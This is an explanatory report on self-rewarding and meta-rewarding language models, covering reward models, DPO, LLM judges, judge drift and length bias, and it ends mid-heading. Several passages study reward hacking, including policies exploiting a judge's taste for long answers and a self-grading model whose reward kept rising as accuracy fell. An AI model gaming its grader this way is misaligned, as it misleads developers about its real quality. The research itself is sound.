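# Self-Rewarding Language Models and Jointly Trained Judges: What the Objective Is When the Grader Changes Too

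## How a language model is trained on a grader's scores

A self-rewarding language model learns from scores it gives to its own answers. In the usual way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The grader is usually a separate system that stays the same while the model trains. In self-rewarding training, the model is its own grader, so the grader changes whenever the model does. Related methods use a separate judge but keep training it during the run. In both cases, it becomes hard to say what goal the training is pushing the model towards.

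Most of the puzzle comes from small changes to a standard recipe, so the recipe is worth knowing in some detail.

### The policy and the reward model

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, the *policy* is whatever picks the actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function that takes a state and returns a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to prompt x with text y. One prompt and one answer make up a complete episode.

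In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and nothing the thermostat learns can change that rule. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for "a good answer", so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number to use as the reward.

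The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI. As preparation, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Two steps followed:

1. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for a dataset of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
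2. The team held the reward model fixed and trained the policy to score well on it, using about 31,000 prompts.

A *frozen judge* is a judge whose weights don't change while the policy trains, like the reward model in step 2. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

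*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of one of these human judgements from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between model answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied with just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset holds the two answers and the choice. But the preferred answer was more accurate, longer and more courteous, and a reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn to give higher scores for any of those features.

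To get from choices to numbers, most teams use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives about 73%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The fit is imperfect. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors from the training group about 72% of the time and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

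The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, which they did by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A raw score from a reward model therefore means little by itself, which matters when an experimenter reports that a model's average score went up.

### Turning a score into a weight update

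With the reward model frozen, the policy's objective fits on one line:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) report in *Back to Basics* that the model's text becomes less coherent without it.

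Text comes in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no smooth slope to follow from the score back to the weights. The *policy gradient* gets round this by sampling. The policy writes an answer y, the grader scores it, and the weights move by an amount proportional to

( R(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The right-hand factor is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more probable. The bracket is a number that sets how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. R is the score with the KL penalty included, and b is the *baseline*, a reference point for what counts as a good score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that ordinary imitation training has the same form, with this number fixed at 1 instead of depending on the grader's score, so every token of every demonstration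 counts equally.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt and they score 8, 6, 6 and 4. With no baseline, training pushes all four upwards, and the worst gets half as hard a push as the best. Subtracting the group's mean of 6 changes the pushes to +2, 0, 0 and −2, which separates the good answers from the bad much more clearly. Ahmadian and colleagues compare each answer with the average of the *other* answers to the same prompt, which here gives roughly +2.7, 0, 0 and −2.7. They also describe a baseline that takes less compute, the running average of all scores so far. GRPO, a popular variant, subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation, as defined in *OR Else* (2026). InstructGPT used another variant, PPO, which caps the size of each update. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the cap made little difference for language models, and their simplest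 policy gradient beat PPO on every dataset and base model they tried, by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate.

A baseline of this kind reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. One answer's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls, so a bonus given equally to every answer cancels out. A grader that starts scoring every answer one point higher therefore still trains the policy in the same direction. The direction changes only when the grader raises some answers' scores more than others. If it gives all four answers full marks, every difference is zero and the scores carry no information.

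### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that several self-rewarding schemes use. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during optimisation.

The derivation starts from the penalised objective above. For a fixed reward function r, that objective has an exact solution:

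π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by a normalising constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other at β = 1, about 1.1 times at β = 10, and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

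The solution also runs backwards. Rearranging it gives r(x, y) = β log( π_new(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x), so every policy implies a reward function: whatever the policy has made more likely than the reference did, it implicitly rates higher. Rafailov and colleagues put this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term appears on both sides of the subtraction and drops out. What remains is a loss to minimise, averaged over all the pairs:

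loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Each pair's weight in the gradient is large when the policy still ranks the two answers the wrong way round, and close to zero when it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

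DPO runs identically whether a person, a reward model or the policy itself picked the winner of each pair. Its exact solution assumes that the reward function r and the reference model stay fixed, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit in its derivation. If r changes as the policy π changes, as it can in self-rewarding models, the formula still describes a single step taken with the current r, but it no longer gives the policy that training converges to.

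### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and a capable language model can supply them instead. In this method, called *LLM-as-a-judge*, a developer gives a language model a question and one or more answers and asks for a score or a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which drew on 58 human experts and thousands of ordinary users, strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge in training in a simple way. GPT-4o reads a factual question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and the policy earns 1 if GPT-4o marks its answer correct and 0 otherwise.

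A judge's *rubric* is its written scoring instructions. A one-paragraph rubric in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score without improving the quality that the score was meant to track. During the factual training with GPT-4o, the researchers noted that a weaker judge may pass answers that are very long and wrong. A policy trained against such a judge would learn to ramble. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes r*, what the developers want, from r̃, the score they can compute. Early in training, answers that do better on r̃ tend to be better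 on r* too. Under heavy optimisation, the policy moves into unusual kinds of answer where the grader had little training data, and a higher r̃ may no longer mean a higher r*. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Freezing the judge does nothing to prevent reward hacking, but it makes hacking easier to study because a researcher can use the same judge to evaluate old and new answers and compare its judgments with people's.

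When AI feedback was first used to train chat models, the grader was still fixed. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model picked whichever of two answers fitted a principle better. The team then trained a preference model on those choices and optimised the policy against it, much as OpenAI had done with human judgements. One attraction was speed, because changing the objective no longer required a new round of human labelling. Wang and colleagues object that this optimises the policy toward another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. That is a fair worry, though the approximation does at least stay fixed during the training run.

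### Three ways the grader can change

Graders changed during training before language models were used as judges. In 2017 experiments included in Lambert's history, Paul Christiano and colleagues kept training a reward predictor on human comparisons while their agent learned to play Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a team can gather comparisons on its latest policy, train a new reward model and repeat the process. In both cases, the grader changed because people supplied new comparisons.

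Newer schemes let the grader change during training, to different degrees. The grader can share its weights with the policy, so that updating one also updates the other. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* because they wanted the grader to improve along with the model, which a frozen grader cannot do. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that accurate rewards are harder to ensure when the same model both writes and grades.

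The grader can also be a calculation on the policy's own outputs, such as one that gives a point to every answer that matches the policy's most common answer to that question. Such a grader needs no weights of its own, but it changes whenever the policy's typical outputs change. Finally, developers can update a judge during the run using outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key. This evidence is an *anchor*, a source of information about quality that the training does not alter. A single scheme can combine these designs.

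With a frozen judge, the objective is whatever that judge rewards, and the developers have the judge before training starts. If the judge changes along with the policy, which version is the policy learning to satisfy, and is there a single objective at all?

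## One model that writes answers and scores them

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University coined the term "self-rewarding language models." They used one set of weights, starting from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, both to answer requests and to grade the answers. They hoped this would let the policy improve beyond the limit set by a frozen grader.

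### The seed data and the rubric

The scheme still starts from human data, all of it from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt. One part consists of 3,200 prompts, each with its top-ranked answer. The other part consists of 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgements, so the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers, had that model write a short justification and a score for each ranked answer, and kept only the judgements whose scores matched the human order. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4 out of 5, because that score was so common. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both parts produced the first model in the series, M₁.

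The same rubric applies throughout. Its points add up, and an answer earns:

1. one point if it is relevant and gives some information;
2. a second if it covers a substantial part of the question;
3. a third if it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way;
4. a fourth if it clearly comes from an AI assistant's perspective and is direct, comprehensive and well organised;
5. a fifth if it fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous.

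The judge writes up to 100 words of justification and then the score. None of the points explicitly requires the answer to be correct.

The wording of the rubric made a surprisingly large difference. The team first tried a rubric from earlier work that described five grades of quality and asked the judge to choose one. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers alone agreed with the human ranking of a pair of answers 26.6% of the time with that rubric and 65.1% of the time with the additive one.

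### One round, step by step

A round turns the current model into the next one:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The current model scores each answer three times with the rubric, and the team averages the three scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the team discards the prompt.
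5. DPO trains the current model on all the pairs, which gives the next model.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The answers and scores below are invented.

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: blot, rinse, soak, with a reason for each step | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B: the same steps without reasons | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C: "Try a stain remover" | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
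| D: a long passage on the chemistry of wine with one useful tip | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |

A becomes the preferred answer and C the rejected one. B and D are not used. DPO then makes A more likely relative to C. It uses only their order, so the 1.67-point gap between them does not affect the update.

That makes the method sensitive to stray scores. Suppose four answers are equally good, and eleven of the twelve judgements are 4 and one is 5. The answer that received the 5 averages 4.33, the others average 4.00, and the prompt produces a training pair that counts as much as A against C. If the twelfth judgement had also been a 4, the prompt would have produced no pair.

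Yuan and colleagues trained a second series of models without the 1,630 judging examples. These models sometimes did not follow the scoring format, and when they did, their scores typically converged to 4. So the first round produced only 541 usable pairs and the second 429, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main series. The models still improved a little, but they ended up far behind the main series.

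The rejected answers also mattered. Fine-tuning on 11,254 answers with a perfect score, without the rejected ones, did no better than the baseline, winning 29% of comparisons to the baseline's 30%.

### What stays fixed and what moves

The rubric's text, the seed data and the model that writes the prompts, Llama 2-Chat, stay the same in every round of this loop. The loop also depends on an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2. Every 200 steps of DPO training, the team saved a copy of the model, and Claude 2 compared its answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. The team used these comparisons to decide when to stop training, so Claude 2 influenced which version of the model became the next judge.

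The DPO pairs contain answers to ordinary prompts and no judgements, but the model uses the same weights to write answers and to score them. Training M₂ to write better stain-removal advice therefore also changes how it will score such advice. The procedure does not check whether M₂ would give answers A to D the same scores that M₁ gave them.

The judge changes only between rounds. M₁ writes and scores every answer before DPO starts, so each round on its own is ordinary training against a frozen judge.

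### What the three models could do

| | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Maths, coding and reasoning conversations (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other conversations (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

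The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 chooses between the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's. M₃ ranked above Claude 2 (17.19%) and one release of GPT-4 (15.76%). In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M₃ to M₂ 47.7% of the time, preferred M₂ 12.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and each successive model beat the baseline by a larger margin.

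It is unclear how much of this improvement is real, because GPT-4 and the human judges may simply have preferred longer answers. Answers became more than twice as long between M₁ and M₃, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length is known to correlate with higher estimated quality. A later replication on a smaller model suggests that length doesn't explain all of the improvement, since AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.73% to 19.92% over four rounds of plain self-rewarding.

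The method was weakest at mathematics. It didn't help on AlpacaEval's maths and logic prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell slightly in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to their seed prompts, few of which involve reasoning, and suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The rubric may also have contributed, because a judge that awards points for relevance, coverage and tone can give a high score to a confident but wrong solution.

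*Self-Rewarding Language Models* lists reward hacking, safety and the effect of running more rounds among the things it did not study, so it doesn't show whether M₃ had begun to exploit its own judging. A later experiment shows that a self-grading model can do this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers kept training such a model long after its accuracy had levelled off, and its accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

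### Whether the judge improved

Yuan and colleagues report that the judge's agreement with human rankings rose by three percentage points over two rounds of training that included no new judging examples. They suggest that judging is a kind of instruction-following, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following a rubric.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the gain in agreement came from the seed examples, which raised it from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-rewarding took place. The test set has 541 examples from the same collection as the seed data. If each example is one scored answer, as seems likely, the set contains roughly 500 pairs, and three percentage points is about 15 of them. Of the four other measures of judging, two rank correlations with the human order rose slightly between M₂ and M₃. The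 share of prompts on which the judge reproduced the whole human ranking stayed at 14.3%, and the share of its perfect scores that went to people's favourite answer fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

The paper also does not test this explanation separately, for example by improving a model's instruction-following in some other way and checking whether its judging improves too. The judge may have improved a little for the reason the paper gives. The model may also have learned a preference, perhaps for longer answers, that the people who ranked the Open Assistant answers happened to share.

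### Scoring reasoning one step at a time

One response to the weak maths results was to change what the model judges. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that a single score for a long solution is too coarse to show where it went wrong and too hard to assign reliably. In their test, GPT-4o's agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions to hard maths problems and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

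Their model therefore builds a solution one step at a time. It proposes six versions of the next step, compares them in pairs, and counts how many comparisons each version wins. The version with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a preference pair with the version that has the fewest. If all six tie, the procedure goes back a step. Once the solutions are complete, DPO trains the model on the pairs of steps.

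The researchers tried this on maths-specialised Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and ran three rounds after the initial fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole-answer scoring | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, step-by-step judging | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole-answer scoring | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
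| 72B, step-by-step judging | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Step-by-step judging has the higher average score at both model sizes, but the averages overstate its advantage. Two of the six benchmarks are small competition sets, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, and each counts as much as benchmarks with thousands of problems. The larger model solved eight more problems on those two sets, which accounts for about four fifths of its average gain. It gained about one point each on the large benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The smaller model's rise on MATH, from 69.5 to 73.3, is more convincing.

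These experiments also provide more evidence on whether a judge improves on its own. The larger model picked the better step in 95.6% of test cases at both M₁ and M₄, while the smaller one went from 92.8% to 92.2%. Both had little room to improve, so the results don't refute the idea. They do show that a model can get better at maths over three rounds while its judging stays about the same.

The high starting point owed a lot to outside help. To make the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, used it to find good and bad steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the judgements. They kept only judgements where o1 agreed with the separate model and gave the same verdict when the two steps were swapped. The loop that followed was self-contained, but its initial judge had been trained on examples made with much stronger systems.

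On MATH, the larger model's solutions also went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step length grew from 61 to 97. Multiplying the two suggests that whole solutions stayed about the same length, whereas the answers of Yuan and colleagues' models kept getting longer. Zhang and colleagues think the longer steps partly reflect what the model prefers when it judges.

### When the best and worst answers look alike

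Another problem is that a model's worst answers improve as the model does, while DPO needs a contrast between good and bad answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected answers in every round. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more similar.

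To see why that would slow learning, take the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

−β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

Here r̂ is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, so the middle factor is the weight that shrinks when the model already ranks the pair correctly. The square bracket sets the direction of the update, combining a push towards the preferred answer y_w with a push away from the rejected answer y_l. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, the pushes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket's size is at most C · ‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the answers and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the gradient shrinks, provided C doesn't grow at the same time.

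They describe the end point as a collapse of training, but they measured only a slowdown. Plain self-rewarding kept improving on AlpacaEval in all four rounds, with win rates of 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. On Arena-Hard, it peaked at 9.4 in the third round and then slipped to 8.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Some narrowing of the gap between a model's best and worst answers can also be a sign of successful training, because the gap shrinks when the worst answers improve.

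Their remedy takes the two halves of each pair from different times:

- **The rejected answer** can come from the past. The current model scores seven of its own answers and seven from the initial fine-tuned model, and the lowest-scoring of all fourteen becomes the rejected one.
- **The preferred answer** can come from the future. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary, slightly better model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above its own best, that answer becomes the preferred one.

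A second DPO run then restarts from the current model with the improved pairs. Each round takes about twice as much computation, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of the original. Llama 3.1 8B reached a 29.44% win rate, against 19.69% for plain self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from the old answers, since four rounds with those alone and no temporary model reached 29.06%. The advantage was much smaller on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, at 33.66% against 32.91%.

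The old answers provide contrast, but they aren't an anchor in this report's sense, because the current model still scores every answer. A change in its standards would affect the scores of both old and new answers.

One of their side experiments, which bears on the original case for self-rewarding, replaced the model's own judging with AutoJ, a ready-made frozen judge. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ did about as well as self-judging. The 13-billion-parameter version reached a best win rate of 28.94%, compared with 19.69% for plain self-rewarding. Correcting for length removed much of that advantage, leaving best scores of 21.43% with the frozen judge and 19.92% with self-judging. The frozen judge also did better on Arena-Hard. At least for an 8-billion-parameter model, then, a larger frozen judge was no more limiting than self-judging.

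### Smaller models and more rounds

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds on one large model, but self-rewarding has worked less well on smaller models. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. Scoring with a written rubric made these models worse from the first round, so the researchers instead used the reward implied by DPO, which is high when the current model assigns an answer a higher probability than the starting model did. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks changed little for Llama 3, from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. For Llama 2 it fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then to 40.1%.

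They blame forced choices. The method has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, and it then treats the pick as certain. As evidence, they compared how successive models ranked the same five answers to each prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, M₁ and M₂ scored −0.22 on average. The two models chose the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance. This is a plain example of judge drift, though the judge here uses probabilities rather than a rubric.

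CREAM gives preference labels less weight when successive judges disagree. If the current and previous models' rankings agree at a rate of 0.75, each pair gets weight 0.75 as labelled and 0.25 with the winner and loser swapped. With this method, Llama 3 reached 83.4% after two rounds and Llama 2 reached 50.5%. But agreement between two versions of one model is weak evidence that either is right, and the judges ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly.

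*TPMM-DPO* (2026) also finds that gains can end quickly. Plain iterative DPO, the training loop that self-rewarding uses, peaked at a length-controlled score of 28.7 in its second round and fell to 23.4 in the third. Using a weighted blend of earlier models as the reference model kept scores rising to 38.8.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why early rounds help and later ones add little. In its simplified version, the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model gives it, so training favours answers that are already likely. The theory uses a number κ, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt. A model that gives its top answer a 1% chance has κ = 100, and one that gives it 50% has κ = 2. A high starting κ makes a single round unreliable, but Fu, Wang and colleagues prove that its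 influence shrinks each round by a factor of about 1/(1 + √(nc)), where n is the number of training examples per round and c is the lowest probability the model ever gives its top answer. With n = 4,000 and c = 0.01, the factor is about one seventh, so a few rounds would remove most of the effect of a poor start. After that, the remaining error depends mainly on the amount of data, which fits the pattern of quick gains followed by a plateau.

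Under the theory, a model succeeds when it puts most of its probability on the answer it scores highest, whether or not that answer is correct. The theory also fits short answers better than long ones. If a model gives each word of a 200-word reply a 90% chance, the whole reply has a probability of less than one in a billion. With that value as c in the formula, the influence of the starting point would take about 400 rounds to halve.

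## Training the judge on the model's opinion of its own judgements

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, every training pair consists of answers, so the judge changes only as a side effect of learning to answer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that this was why the gains level off. They argued that a judge that doesn't improve soon limits what training can achieve, and that the policy may then start to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their method, first released in July 2024, adds training pairs made of judgements. A *meta-judge* reads two judgements of the same answer and picks the better one. A single model, with one set of weights, writes the answers, judges them and acts as the meta-judge.

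### One round of meta-rewarding

The team started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples and kept the same additive rubric, so some human rankings went in at the start. Each round used 5,000 prompts:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judges every answer eleven times with the rubric, and the team averages the scores. Early experiments showed no benefit from more than eleven.
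3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer become an answer pair, under a length rule described below.
4. The team picks the answer whose eleven scores vary most, because that is where the judge is least certain.
5. Acting as meta-judge, the model compares that answer's judgements two at a time. It sees the prompt, the answer, the rubric and both judgements, explains which judgement applies the rubric more accurately, and names a winner. It compares each pair twice, once in each order.
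6. A rating formula turns the wins and losses into one number per judgement. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements become a judgement pair.
7. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

In the stain example, one judgement might give the long passage on the chemistry of wine a 4 for thorough background, and another might give it a 2 for burying its only useful tip. If the meta-judge prefers the second judgement, DPO makes the model more likely to write judgements with similar reasoning and scores.

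Eleven judgements make 55 pairs and therefore 110 comparisons per prompt. A full round can need 550,000 comparisons on top of 385,000 judgements.

The two orders are there because a model comparing texts often favours whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Wu and colleagues also weight each win by how rare wins from that position are:

ω₁ = (wins from second place) / (all wins), ω₂ = (wins from first place) / (all wins)

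If the first judgement shown wins 68% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.32 and a win from second place counts 0.68. The total credit that judgement m earns against judgement n goes into a table, the battle matrix:

B_mn = ω₁ · [m wins when shown first] + ω₂ · [m wins when shown second]

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. A judgement that wins in both orders scores 1, and its opponent scores 0. If the meta-judge always picks whichever judgement comes first, both score 0.32, so neither gains an advantage. Swapping the order therefore cancels pure position bias whatever the weights are. The weights determine how much each judgement scores in such a split, and how much a single win scores when the other comparison ends in a tie or an unreadable verdict.

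The team then finds the ratings ε that maximise

Σ B_mn · log σ( ε_m − ε_n )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to judgements instead of answers. Wu and colleagues call the ratings Elo scores, after the chess system. They also dropped any judgement pair whose winner exceeded a length limit, because the meta-judge tended to prefer longer judgements.

Judgement pairs appear only in the first two of the four rounds. The last two used answer pairs alone, as in ordinary self-rewarding. Wu and colleagues don't say outright why they stopped using judgement pairs, but they report that the meta-judge's position bias persisted and "hindered further improvements" in the third round.

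### Choosing short winners and long losers

Yuan and colleagues' answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. Wu and colleagues blame the judge's taste for long answers and correct for it when they choose the answer pairs. A number ρ between 0 and 1 defines two tiers of scores:

- top tier: from (1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min up to S_max
- bottom tier: from S_min up to (1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max

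S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores among the seven answers. The rule treats answers within a tier as equally good, and chooses the shortest answer in the top tier as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom tier as the rejected one.

With ρ = 0.4 and scores running from 3.0 to 5.0, the top tier starts at 0.6 × 5.0 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 4.2, and the bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 5.0 = 3.8. The seven answers below are invented.

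| Answer | Average score | Length in characters | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2,900 | top |
| B | 4.8 | 2,300 | top |
| C | 4.3 | 1,500 | top |
| D | 4.0 | 1,200 | neither |
| E | 3.7 | 2,600 | bottom |
| F | 3.4 | 1,900 | bottom |
| G | 3.0 | 900 | bottom |

Without length control, A beats G, and the winner is three times as long as the loser. Length control changes the pair to C over E, where the winner is shorter, but it also weakens the contrast in quality by reducing the score gap from 2.0 points to 0.6. The tiers would meet at ρ = 0.5, so 0.4 is close to the largest value the rule allows.

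In the first round the team set ρ to 0, which switches the rule off, and discarded pairs whose winner was longer than 2,500 characters. They then used 0.32 for two rounds and 0.4 for the last. The rule appears to have kept answers from getting much longer. The average AlpacaEval answer was 1,943 characters before the first round and 2,003 after the fourth. With ρ set to 0 in the last round, it would have been 2,212.

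### What improved

Wu and colleagues ran self-rewarding with length control as a comparison. The table shows AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts.

| | Seed model | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | 22.9% | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
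| AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding | 22.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 20.6% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding | 20.6% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for an 8-billion-parameter model. It put the model about level with one trained by SPPO, a similar iterative method that reached 38.8% using an external reward model built on human and GPT-4 data. The model improved in 17 of 18 prompt categories, though only slightly in maths and travel. The training prompts had only one turn. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the first-turn score rose from 8.32 to 8.74 and the second-turn score fell slightly from 7.91 to 7.84.

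It is harder to say how much of this comes from training the judge. Most of the improvement also shows up in the comparison runs, which never trained on judgements. On Arena-Hard, the final difference between the two methods is 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. On AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding's lead was 0.6 points after round 3 and grew to 4.0 in round 4, when neither method was training on judgements. In that round, ρ was 0.4 for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for the comparison. That doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the comparison reached only 35.8% with ρ at 0.3. Perhaps judge training helped late, by improving the answer pairs. But Wu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so luck could account for part of the gap.

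Replacing the model's own judging with Starling, an external reward model with 34 billion parameters, gave 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for meta-rewarding. The researchers suspect that Starling's preference for long answers caused the lower result.

### Whether the judge got better

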